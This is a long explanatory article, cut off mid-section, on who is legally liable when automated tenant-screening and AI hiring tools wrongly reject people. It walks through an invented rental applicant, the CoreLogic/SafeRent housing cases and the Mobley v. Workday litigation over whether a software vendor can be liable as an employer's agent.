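# What lawsuits over automated screening tools show about who is liable for AI errors

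## Who is involved when an automated screening tool makes a mistake?

Automated screening is the use of software to score, rank, filter or reject people who apply for a home, a job, insurance or a public benefit. In the United States it spread through rental housing from the 1990s, when companies began building private databases from newly digitized court and credit records. Most landlords now consult some kind of screening report, according to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022). Employers, insurers and government agencies use comparable tools. People who believe such a tool wrongly turned them away have sued, and because several companies usually contribute to one refusal, much of the litigation concerns which of them is liable.

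Four parties recur in these cases. The person screened is applying for something or already receiving it. The deployer is the landlord, employer, insurer or agency that uses the tool and announces the result. The vendor builds or sells the tool. The data source supplies the records the tool uses, and may be a court, a credit bureau or a data broker. A data broker is a firm that collects records in bulk and resells them.

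One company can be both the screening vendor and the data supplier. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, a tenant-screening vendor, searched its own database of criminal records from over 800 jurisdictions, according to *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), a decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The landlord is the vendor's customer, but applicants generally pay for their own screening through application fees, typically $40 to $59. The CFPB suggested that applicants may care more about accuracy than either the landlord or the vendor does.

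### One application, from record to refusal

Marisol Garcia is an invented applicant who holds a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers most of her rent. She applies for an apartment in a large managed building and pays a $45 fee. The landlord's software sends her details to a vendor, which buys her credit file from a bureau and looks for evictions in a broker's copy of court records. Vendors often depend on brokers because more than 13,000 American courts hold such records and no government database combines them all. To avoid missing anything, the vendor searches by first initial and surname, and it finds an eviction case against a Miguel Garcia in the next county.

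The vendor's formula then converts the file into a score between 200 and 800. The eviction case takes 45 points off Garcia's score and an old hospital debt takes off 35. Her voucher adds nothing, and she scores 570. The landlord has told the vendor to recommend refusal below 600, so the leasing clerk's screen shows "Decline" above a line asking the landlord to verify the records. The clerk has no access to the records and sends a refusal letter the same afternoon.

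Correcting any one of four errors would have got Garcia the apartment. She would have scored 615 without the other man's eviction, or 605 without the hospital debt. Her actual score would have passed if the threshold had been 560. A clerk who opened the file would have seen that the eviction case named somebody else.

### Who could have prevented each error

The vendor had the best chance of catching the wrong record, by matching on full name and date of birth. But a manual check of court data costs around $7, while vendors rarely pay more than $1 for a credit report or court record, according to the CFPB. Only five of the 17 vendors it reviewed advertised any manual verification. Data sources can tighten their matching too. After a legal settlement, the three national credit bureaus began requiring a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a birth date before attaching a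 public record to a credit file, which removed civil judgments and nearly half of tax liens from credit reports. Tenant-screening companies did not adopt this requirement. Garcia's surname also put her at greater risk of a mismatch than most people, since 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population. She could do little beforehand, because applicants seldom know which vendor a landlord uses or see the report before the decision.

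The hospital debt, by contrast, is Garcia's. The fault is in the formula, which counts an unpaid medical bill against a tenant whose rent a public agency mostly pays, and so may shut out some racial groups more than others. Whether the landlord or the vendor could have removed that criterion depends on the product. Some vendors let landlords write their own "knock-out" rules, such as no evictions or a minimum income, while others sell a score from a formula of their own. Garcia's landlord bought a score, so only the vendor could change the weights, although the landlord could have declined to apply the score to voucher holders. Two leading housing cases differ in the same way. CoreLogic's customers chose which criminal records counted, whereas the plaintiffs suing another vendor, SafeRent, alleged that landlords could not alter its scoring.

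A sound formula applied to a correct file can still produce a bad refusal if the threshold is wrong. Suppose that tenants who scored between 560 and 600 had paid this landlord as reliably as everyone else. The landlord picked the threshold and holds the payment records, so it could have found this out. Its vendor could have helped by explaining what a score of 600 predicts. In practice, landlords have little information about what scores predict. The CFPB found no independent public validation of vendors' models, and two of the larger vendors defined a bad tenancy differently. The agency's limited monitoring suggested that property managers put little effort into refining their criteria while a building's overall results stayed steady.

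The last error, the missing human check, belongs mainly to the deployer, which decides what its staff can see and what they must do before refusing someone. A deployer can have a good reason to limit what staff see. In the CoreLogic case, the landlord had set the software to hide full reports from on-site employees because it worried that leasing commissions would sway them. A leasing agent then announced a refusal without following the on-screen instruction to verify the records, as the Second Circuit recounts. Vendors also influence this step through design, since showing staff only a recommendation hides any errors in the underlying records.

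### The legal ideas that sort these errors

Each of the four errors caused Garcia's refusal in the everyday sense that the outcome would have changed without it. Courts usually also require proximate cause, a link between conduct and harm close enough for the law to impose liability. How close it must be depends on the claim. Under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, the plaintiff must show what the Supreme Court has called a "direct relation" between the conduct and the harm, not just that the defendant could foresee the harm. Liability normally stops at the first step after the defendant's act. Vendors therefore emphasize what the landlord does after receiving the report. SafeRent's lawyers argued that it only scored applicants and left the decision to landlords, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. CoreLogic won largely because its customer's own choices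 came between the product and the refusal.

Causation is only one element of a claim, and the others depend on whether the plaintiff sues for negligence or under a statute. For negligence, which is a judge-made claim, Garcia would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused her a loss. A statute sets out the duty and who owes it, and may not require all of those elements. The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes a duty similar to reasonable care. It requires companies that compile consumer reports, which are reports about a person used to decide on credit, housing, work or similar matters, to follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy. The Act fits Garcia's complaint about the stranger's eviction case in her file but does little for her complaint about the hospital debt, which the report stated correctly.

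When a criterion is accurate but unfair, the usual claim is disparate impact, which means that a practice has an unequal and unjustified effect on a protected group. The plaintiff does not have to prove intent. Taking care is not a defense in itself, so a landlord that studied its policy thoroughly can still lose. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) traces the idea to a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company's job requirements and explains how the burden of proof shifts between the two sides.

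As the plaintiff, Garcia would first have to identify a particular practice, such as counting medical debt, and show that it causes a substantial disadvantage for Hispanic applicants. A statistical gap alone is not enough, because it might have another cause. If she succeeds, the defendant must justify the practice, perhaps with evidence that people with medical debts miss more rent payments. She can still win by proving that a less discriminatory policy would serve the same purpose, such as scoring voucher holders only on the share of rent they pay themselves. The same analysis can apply to the threshold, which is also a policy.

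Disparate-impact claims have lost some federal support. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In January 2026, the US housing department, HUD (2026), proposed deleting its regulation on the three-step test in housing cases, which would leave the matter to the courts. The proposal was still not final in August. The Congressional Research Service notes that private plaintiffs can still sue, and they brought most of the cases relevant here.

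A legal agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, usually under the other's control, as a broker does for a home seller. The term is unrelated to "AI agent", which means an AI system that carries out a task through its own sequence of actions. The party a legal agent works for is sometimes liable for the agent's wrongs, so Garcia might argue that her landlord is responsible for discrimination by a vendor it hired. The agent itself can also be liable. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, includes an employer's agents in its definition of "employer". The plaintiffs suing Workday, a vendor of hiring software, could use that wording to bring claims against the company even though it had never been their prospective employer.

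### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

Few screening cases have reached trial, and a ruling against a vendor may mean that the company broke the law or only that a claim can continue. The earliest common ruling is on a motion to dismiss. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* describes this motion as a legal "So what?", in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff has no claim even if every allegation is true. The judge assumes the factual allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a plausible claim. If the judge denies the motion, the case can proceed on that legal theory, but nobody has proved anything yet. A dismissal isn't always final either. In March 2026 the judge in the Workday case dismissed California-law claims by people from outside the state, but let them try again with more facts.

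A judge's statements at this stage can be mistaken for findings. A news report on the website of Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the plaintiffs, quotes the judge in the SafeRent case as writing that the company "effectively controls the decision" on a rental application. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023), the judge was working from the facts as the plaintiffs alleged them, and SafeRent had not yet had to answer them with evidence.

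Judges usually consider summary judgment after the two sides have exchanged documents and questioned witnesses. The judge decides whether any genuine dispute remains about a fact that matters, reading the evidence in favor of the side opposing the motion. Granting summary judgment settles the claim without a trial. If a vendor is denied summary judgment, it has not been found liable, but the claim still needs a trial.

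At trial, a jury or a judge sitting alone weighs the evidence and decides what probably happened. This is the first point at which a disputed allegation can become a finding. After a ten-day trial without a jury in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC*, Bryant (2023) cleared CoreLogic of housing discrimination but awarded one plaintiff $4,000 under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Six days later, the judge in Massachusetts allowed part of the suit against SafeRent, the same company under a new name, to proceed. The two rulings are compatible because the first judge had weighed evidence about a criminal-records product, while the second had assumed that a complaint about a score was true. Neither ruling binds other judges.

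Appeals courts decide questions of law afresh, but they do not hear the witnesses again and overturn a finding of fact only if it is clearly wrong. The Second Circuit treats proximate cause as a finding of fact. When it ruled for CoreLogic in February 2026, its statements of law, such as the requirement of a direct relation, became binding on federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Judges elsewhere may choose to follow them. The court also upheld the finding that CoreLogic had not caused the refusal, but that finding rests on evidence about one product and one landlord, so a case with different evidence could end differently. A plaintiff's win at trial can also be reversed on appeal, as the $4,000 award was in this case.

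A settlement is a contract in which the defendant typically pays money or changes a practice, denies wrongdoing, and avoids a decision on who was right. It sets no precedent and binds only the parties, so one defendant's settlement need not end the case against another. In the CoreLogic case, the landlord settled with the family it had refused, and the vendor kept litigating for years.

In a class action for damages, a settlement binds every class member who does not opt out, including people who took no part in the negotiations. A judge must therefore approve the deal, but the judge considers whether its terms are fair to the class, not whether the defendant broke the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) required SafeRent to hand over the names of Massachusetts applicants for whom the company had recommended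 "decline" or "accept with conditions", so that an administrator could notify them. The order certified the class only for the settlement, and SafeRent remained free to oppose certification if the deal fell through.

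## Can a company that sells hiring software be liable as the employer's agent?

In February 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, but not the employers that had turned him down. Workday is a California company that sells human-resources software, including the web pages many large employers use to collect and sort job applications. The federal laws against job discrimination regulate employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, has ruled that the company can be liable as the employers' legal agent if its tools discriminate. No court has decided whether they do. The parties now dispute how many applicants can sue together, which depends partly on what the tools did and for whom.

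### What Mobley alleged

Lin set out Mobley's factual allegations, which she had to take as true, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday, and all of them turned him down.

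A typical application began on a site such as LinkedIn, where a link took him to a Workday page inside the employer's website. There he created an account and submitted a resume showing that he graduated from Morehouse in 1995. Some employers also required a Workday-branded assessment or personality test, and he alleged that people with depression or anxiety tend to do worse on these. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had requirements that matched the contract work he was already doing there. He applied for another, at the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected by 1:50 a.m.

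The Unum rejection, the best-known fact in the case, came in the middle of the night, which suggests that software sent it but doesn't show whose rule the software applied. If Unum had told the system to refuse anyone without a particular qualification, the system could have sent the email just as quickly. Lin drew the inference in Mobley's favor, but the difference between Workday's criteria and the employer's has mattered ever since.

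### How the judge reached the legal-agent theory

Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 and let him try again. In the new version, he argued that Workday was covered by Title VII, the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged forty and over. His three alternative theories were that Workday was an employment agency, a legal agent of the employers, or an "indirect employer", meaning a company that interferes with someone's access to a job elsewhere. On July 12, 2024, Lin rejected the employment-agency theory, accepted the legal-agent theory and left the indirect-employer theory undecided.

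Under these laws, an employment agency is a business that regularly undertakes to "procure" employees for an employer. Lin read "procure" as finding people. Mobley had found every opening himself and encountered Workday only after he had decided to apply. Under Lin's reading, sorting people who have already applied does not count as procuring them.

Lin's argument for the legal-agent theory starts with the text. All three laws forbid employers to discriminate, and all three define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Read together, these provisions also forbid an employer's agent to discriminate. Workday answered that the definition only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. It added that making agents liable too would leave the separate provisions on employment agencies without a purpose. Lin disagreed because the two categories cover different conduct. An employment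 agency breaks one set of rules if it discriminates in referring people, and a legal agent breaks another if it discriminates in rejecting people on the employer's behalf.

The text does not settle which of the many companies that work for an employer count as its agents. Lin's test covers an outside company if the employer has handed it a function that employers traditionally perform themselves. She drew the test from older cases that did not involve AI. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court remarked that an employer cannot escape its responsibilities by delegating discriminatory programs to "corporate shells", and it pointed to the words "any agent". In *Williams v. City of Montgomery* (1984), the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that a third party with delegated control over matters such as hiring or firing can itself be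 an "employer". In *Spirt v. Teachers Insurance* (1982), the Second Circuit applied Title VII to an outside administrator of retirement benefits whose mortality tables led to higher payments for men.

These cases support Lin's test but do not require it. The *Manhart* remark is in a footnote and mainly concerns the employer. *Williams* and *Spirt* come from circuits whose decisions do not bind federal courts in California. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had not ruled on outside agents.

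Lin then asked whether Mobley had described a delegation of this kind. Deciding who gets an interview is central to hiring. Workday advertised on its website that its software could "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". "Dispositioning" is recruiters' jargon for recording what happens to an application. Mobley also alleged that the software used machine learning to recommend some candidates and reject others. Lin concluded that, on those allegations, the software did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

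Lin saw no reason to treat Workday differently because its tools are software. In *Spirt*, the Second Circuit had considered only the job the employer delegated, not whether clerks or a machine did the calculations. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the *Spirt* administrator could have avoided liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less. Employers could likewise use software to make firing, pay and promotion decisions, leaving people harmed by those decisions with little recourse.

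She also limited the theory. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its product plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Neither is the provider of the email service used to send the rejections.

At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects every graduate of a historically Black college to employers that have no idea it does so. Workday's counsel accepted that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the filter. Unless the vendor is liable, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. Lin called this "the very gap" that the legal-agent theory exists to fill. The gap is somewhat narrower than it looks, because the employers could still face disparate-impact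 claims, which require no intent. An applicant like Mobley faces a more practical difficulty, because he would have to sue 100 employers separately, each of which had refused him once or a few times and might know little about how the tool worked.

### What survived and what did not

Being a legal agent only makes Workday a possible defendant, and Mobley still needed a plausible claim of discrimination. Workday objected that he had not identified a particular practice, because its tools vary with each customer's preferences. Lin replied that more than 100 rejections across many industries made it plausible that the tools shared some component that worked against him. She compared his record to 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics all being rejected by a single employer. The comparison is generous to Mobley because all his applications came from one person, so something else about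 him, such as how he writes a resume, could explain the rejections. It also assumes that Workday's AI assessed him each time, which the complaint could not show.

Lin therefore let the disparate-impact claims go forward but dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, but knowing about an effect is different from intending it. Lin allowed him to seek to revive those claims if he finds evidence of intent.

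She also dismissed a claim that Workday had aided and abetted its customers' discrimination under California law. That claim required Mobley to name employers that discriminated and show that Workday knew about it, but he had blamed only Workday. Plaintiffs who use the legal-agent theory don't have to do either, which is much of its practical value.

### The objections to treating a vendor as a legal agent

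The main precedent against Mobley is *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII or the age discrimination law. Workday's lawyers did not argue until the hearing that *Miller* ruled out agent liability altogether. Lin held that this was too late but addressed the argument anyway. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned that Congress exempted small employers from these laws, so it was unlikely to have meant to make individual employees liable, and that an employer liable for a supervisor's discrimination will soon stop it. Lin found that neither reason applied to Workday, because it is a large company and Mobley had not alleged that its customers controlled its algorithms as closely as employers control their supervisors.

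In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay in the Stanford Law Review's online edition, Chang (2026) defends this answer and calls Workday's reading of *Miller* a "regional outlier". Chang also cites older Ninth Circuit decisions that extended Title VII duties beyond the direct employer. One of them, *Bates v. Pacific Maritime Association*, concerned a company that had displaced an earlier employer and inherited its obligations under a court-approved settlement, which is quite different from a software contract.

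*Miller* remains a problem for Lin's argument from plain language. A supervisor is an employer's agent in the ordinary legal sense, so reading "any agent" literally would make supervisors liable too, a result the Ninth Circuit rejected. Lin's reading therefore depends on her argument about the laws' purpose, and an appeals court might weigh that purpose differently.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which the Supreme Court decided two weeks before Lin's order, raises another objection. It ended courts' forty-year practice of deferring to federal agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the job-discrimination laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley in April 2024. The agency later deleted its guidance on AI hiring tools as part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact. The legal-agent theory would now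 be weaker if it rested on the EEOC's view.

Chang replies that Lin relied on the statutes and earlier cases, and that the EEOC merely agreed with her reading. Title VII does not define "agent", and in *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992) the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a term with a settled meaning in judge-made law, courts should normally give it that meaning. Chang argues that *Loper Bright* strengthens the agent theory, because it requires judges to find a statute's best meaning with the ordinary tools of interpretation, and the *Darden* rule is one of those tools.

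That reply commits Chang to the traditional definition of agency, which has four parts in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law. The principal, here the employer, must show that it wants the other party to act for it. The other party must act on the principal's behalf, be subject to the principal's control, and agree to the arrangement or start doing the work. A contract with Workday easily meets three of these requirements. Control is harder to establish, because an employer cannot inspect Workday's proprietary model or supervise it as it runs.

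Chang separates the right to control from its use. Under the Restatement, a person can be an agent even if the principal has no right to direct their professional judgment, and a right of control still counts if it is never used. An employer can cancel its contract with the vendor, switch off or reconfigure a feature, audit the results and override a recommendation. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for this arrangement, in which the employer keeps formal control while the vendor's software makes the actual choices.

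This is partly why Workday's factual defense can both hurt and help it. The company stresses that customers decide whether to turn its features on and how to configure them. On Chang's reasoning, that power satisfies the control requirement. But if customers also supplied the criteria, Workday would look like the spreadsheet maker in Lin's example. Workday therefore needs to show that its software only applied its customers' criteria.

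### Tools that only recommend

Workday maintains that its tools do not make hiring decisions, and many vendors sell products that rank candidates for a recruiter to review. Chang would decide such cases by how much recruiters rely on the recommendation in practice. Under this test, the vendor is a legal agent if recruiters almost never depart from its recommendation, because it is then effectively rejecting people, but not if they treat the recommendation as one consideration among several. A vendor that sells a database of candidates without scoring them would not be an agent under this theory. Neither would a publisher that releases an AI model for employers to run themselves, since no employer has delegated anything to it.

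Chang cites *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011) to argue that a person's approval does not cure a biased recommendation. In that case, the Supreme Court held that a subordinate's bias can still be the proximate cause of a dismissal when a manager weighed the matter and made the final decision. Plaintiffs could support a claim of rubber-stamping with a vendor's advertising about how much recruiter time its software saves, or with data showing that nobody interviews candidates below a certain score.

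Chang's test complicates large lawsuits. Recruiters at one company may always follow a score while those at another ignore it, so the same product could make its vendor a legal agent of the first company but not the second. Under Lin's broader view, it is enough that the software participates in the decision. The difference mattered when Mobley sought to bring in other applicants.

### From one applicant to a collective

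In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 16, 2025), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the federal age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. Four other applicants over forty had sworn that they submitted hundreds of applications through Workday and were rejected almost every time. The standard at this stage is low, close to the one for a motion to dismiss, and meeting it only leads the court to authorize a notice inviting others to join.

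Lin found that the applicants had enough in common because they challenged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" people. She reasoned that whether the system disadvantages people over forty has the same answer for every applicant, however much weight a particular employer gave the results. The group she defined covers people aged forty and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, whose applications its AI assessed, and who did not receive a recommendation to hire. The software must also have passed that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

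Workday argued that this group had no members because its software does not recommend anyone. Lin pointed to the company's own written answers, which describe a feature called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts skills from a job posting and a resume, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, even if Workday was right that its AI could not reject people by itself. She left the parties to work out what counts as a recommendation.

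Workday also objected that employers can leave the AI features off and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin had already excluded people who applied to employers that did not use the features, and people screened out solely by criteria the employer had chosen. For Lin, the injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which an applicant can suffer without being the best candidate. Qualifications could matter later, when the court considers who is owed money.

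Workday warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and that the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Chang and others have repeated the figure as the size of the collective, but it counts all rejections, whether or not Workday's AI had assessed the application. Lin called it a rough estimate that did not account for the limits in her definition of the collective. She wrote, "Allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

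In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to Spotlight and Fetch, two features Workday gained by buying a company called HiredScore. Workday argued that they ran on a wholly separate platform. According to Chang, Lin postponed deciding whether their algorithms differ materially and let Workday exclude any customer it could show had received no scores or had not used them. The deadline to opt in was March 7, 2026, according to Wiggins Childs' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from one of Mobley's law firms. More than 15,000 people opted in.

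### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the age law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have held the same with all their judges sitting, as HR Dive noted. Lin's court had reached the opposite conclusion in a 2017 case against the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Workday argued that *Loper Bright* had undermined that ruling because the ruling relied on deference to the EEOC.

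On March 6, 2026, Lin rejected the argument. Bussing explains that under *Loper Bright* judges don't have to follow an agency's reading of a law but may still agree with it. Bussing also considers Workday's arguments weak, but the main one is stronger than that, since two full appeals courts have accepted it. Lin did dismiss a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma, because the complaint did not explain how screening software could detect either condition.

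After the plaintiffs amended their complaint, Lin let most of it proceed on June 22. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that this included the disability claim, which now alleged that the tools could pick up "proxy indicators" of illness, such as medical leave or gaps in employment. Lin removed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer because it screened its own job candidates with the same tools. She had not given the plaintiffs permission to add either.

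The more consequential part of the June ruling concerned state law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday argued that its liability under California's discrimination statute should depend on whether its customers were liable. Lin relied instead on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court held that an employer's legal agent is directly liable for its own regulated conduct. The state-law claims therefore do not require proof that any particular employer broke the law. Lin also allowed applicants from other states to use the California statute, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters.

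Federal appeals normally wait for a final judgment, but Workday asked for permission to appeal the age ruling immediately. Lin refused in July, finding that an early appeal would not "materially advance the ultimate termination of the litigation", as Mealey's reported in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The Ninth Circuit has therefore not yet considered whether applicants can bring these age claims or whether a software vendor can be a legal agent.

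### The dispute over suing together

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. Unlike the age collective, a class would include its members automatically, but the plaintiffs must meet a stricter test of what those members have in common. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' current workers, so that it learns to prefer applicants who resemble them. Workday denies this. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which draws on Reuters, indicates how large the case could be. It reports that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024.

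Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes. One opposes the classes, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer choose whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as a legal agent. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday says that for the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective, "there is no evidence" that its AI assessed them.

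The two sides disagree less about how customers can configure the software than about why that matters. Workday confirmed in its written answers that customers can turn Candidate Skills Match on or off, and Lin's definition of the collective already takes that into account. The answers also support the plaintiffs, because they describe Workday's own method of extracting and comparing skills, which runs once a customer turns the feature on. The plaintiffs allege in their current complaint that employers rely on the results when they hire. The support they cite includes Workday's advertising and the applicants' accounts of automated rejections, which are weaker evidence of what recruiters did with the scores. If Lin came to accept Chang's test, under which a vendor's status depends on how heavily recruiters rely on its output, Workday's argument for deciding job by job would be harder to answer.

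Workday's most specific point comes from the plaintiffs' own declarations, which describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and to nearly 500 that had not. Workday says both groups responded the same way, with a rejection or silence. This weakens the inference that got Mobley past the motion to dismiss, when Lin treated Workday as the common factor behind his failed applications. If fewer than one in five of these employers had enabled a disputed feature, those features cannot explain the refusals at the rest.

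The comparison is much weaker evidence about what happens where the AI is on. Most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs say there were more than 27 million job offers in 2024, about one for every 13 applications. A tool that cut older people's chances from one in 13 to one in 20 would be seriously discriminatory, but people who joined a lawsuit after repeated refusals would report rejection or silence with or without such a tool. Detecting the difference would require the scores, outcomes and ages of many applicants.

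The plaintiffs do not have all of that. Workday says their expert offered no opinion on causation and did not analyze age because the data they obtained does not include it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* describes a ruling of May 29, 2026, that is part of the explanation. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data because the company has no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Some subpoenaed employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

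Beeler also ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's internal bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday told the press in June that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups, but under the ruling it does not have to show the plaintiffs the results. Beeler did order Workday to produce demographic reports on its workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

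The plaintiffs may have caused some of the delay themselves. In January 2026, a week before their class-certification motion was due, they asked for six more months, saying that Workday's late or incomplete production had forced them to postpone "virtually all depositions", according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* timeline reports that Lin said the evidence indicated their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

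Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She will review the age collective more strictly than she did in 2025 because she can now test the plaintiffs' allegations against the evidence. If she breaks it up, its members would have to pursue their claims individually. Workday could still be sued as the employers' agent, but each applicant would have to find out whether an employer had turned on a particular feature, and then prove a disparity with data that neither Workday nor the employers have been willing to supply.

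## Why did one tenant-screening company win in court while another settled?

Workday's main defense is that its customers make the decisions, and a tenant-screening company has already won with that argument. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions persuaded a trial judge in 2023, and a federal appeals court in February 2026, that a landlord's choices had kept a disabled man out of his mother's building. Yet the same company, by then called SafeRent, agreed in 2024 to pay up to $2.275 million to settle a suit over another of its products. Both suits relied on the Fair Housing Act and alleged disparate impact.

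Either of two differences between the cases could explain why CoreLogic won and SafeRent settled. Landlords chose the criteria for CoreLogic's criminal-records tool but not the formula behind the SafeRent Score. CoreLogic also fought its suit through a trial and an appeal, whereas SafeRent signed a settlement eight months after a judge refused to dismiss the main claims.

### How a shoplifting charge kept Mikhail Arroyo out

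CoreLogic sold landlords two ways to search its database of criminal records. CrimCHECK listed every record that matched an applicant. CrimSAFE cost more because it left out records the landlord considered irrelevant. Judge Vanessa Bryant of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut described the settings in her post-trial ruling, *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (2023).

The landlord filled in a grid. Its 36 rows listed types of offense, largely following the FBI's classification, and its four columns separated felony convictions, other convictions, felony charges and other charges. In each of the 144 boxes, the landlord entered a look-back period, which set how many years a record of that kind would count. The maximum was 99 years for a conviction and seven for a charge. A landlord that entered ten years for felony assault convictions and zero for minor theft charges would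 get a match for a felony assault conviction from eight years ago, but not for a shoplifting charge from last year. Among the same applicants over the same period, CrimCHECK found a criminal record for 14% and CrimSAFE for 6%.

When CrimSAFE found a match, it displayed a message, which was "Record(s) Found" by default. Every user could open the underlying record unless the landlord switched off that access. The landlord could reword the message or accept the applicant anyway. CoreLogic's account managers helped new customers with the grid and would tell them what other landlords had chosen, but they said the decision was the customer's.

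One of those customers was WinnResidential, which managed more than 120,000 apartments nationwide, including those in Carmen Arroyo's building in Windham, Connecticut. In July 2015 her son Mikhail suffered a brain injury in an accident and could no longer walk or talk. A court appointed her his conservator so she could act for him. By April 2016 he was ready to leave a nursing home, and she asked to move with him to a two-bedroom apartment.

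On April 26 the property manager typed his details into CrimSAFE. The credit check returned "Accept with Conditions". The criminal check returned "Record(s) Found" and an instruction to verify the records and follow the building's own policies. She could not open the record, because WinnResidential had hidden such records from on-site staff. She told Arroyo that the company had refused her son and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

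The record was a charge of retail theft in Pennsylvania, dating from about a year before the accident. The charge was still pending when WinnResidential refused him, so the match was accurate. Arroyo did not learn the reason for the refusal until December 2016. She sent his medical history to the Pennsylvania court, which told her in April 2017 that the charge was no longer pending. WinnResidential accepted him in June 2017, after he had waited 14 months and ten days after a hearing on the complaint she had filed with Connecticut's human rights commission.

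WinnResidential had reason to reconsider its settings before it refused him. On April 4, 2016, HUD advised landlords that they could not justify a policy of excluding people because of arrests that had not led to a conviction. CoreLogic emailed its customers about the guidance on April 15 and told them that they were responsible for choosing lawful criteria. A WinnResidential vice president replied the next day that she would discuss it with the company's lawyers, and the company refused him ten days later.

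In August 2017, WinnResidential and the building's owner settled the state complaint, agreeing to pay $50,000 and train staff in fair housing law. In April 2018, Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, a nonprofit that had helped her, sued only CoreLogic in federal court. They argued that rejecting applicants over criminal records disproportionately excludes Hispanic and African American people, and that CoreLogic was responsible because it supplied the tool. They also challenged how CoreLogic handled Arroyo's request for the report, which involved separate legal duties.

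### The Second Circuit's answer: no exemption, but no direct cause

After the trial, Bryant first asked whether the Fair Housing Act applied to CoreLogic, and concluded that it did not because the landlord decided who could rent. The U.S. Department of Justice thought this was the wrong question. In its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, a non-party filing to advise the appeals court, it argued that a company can be liable without controlling the final decision. It asked the court to send the case back for an ordinary analysis of causation.

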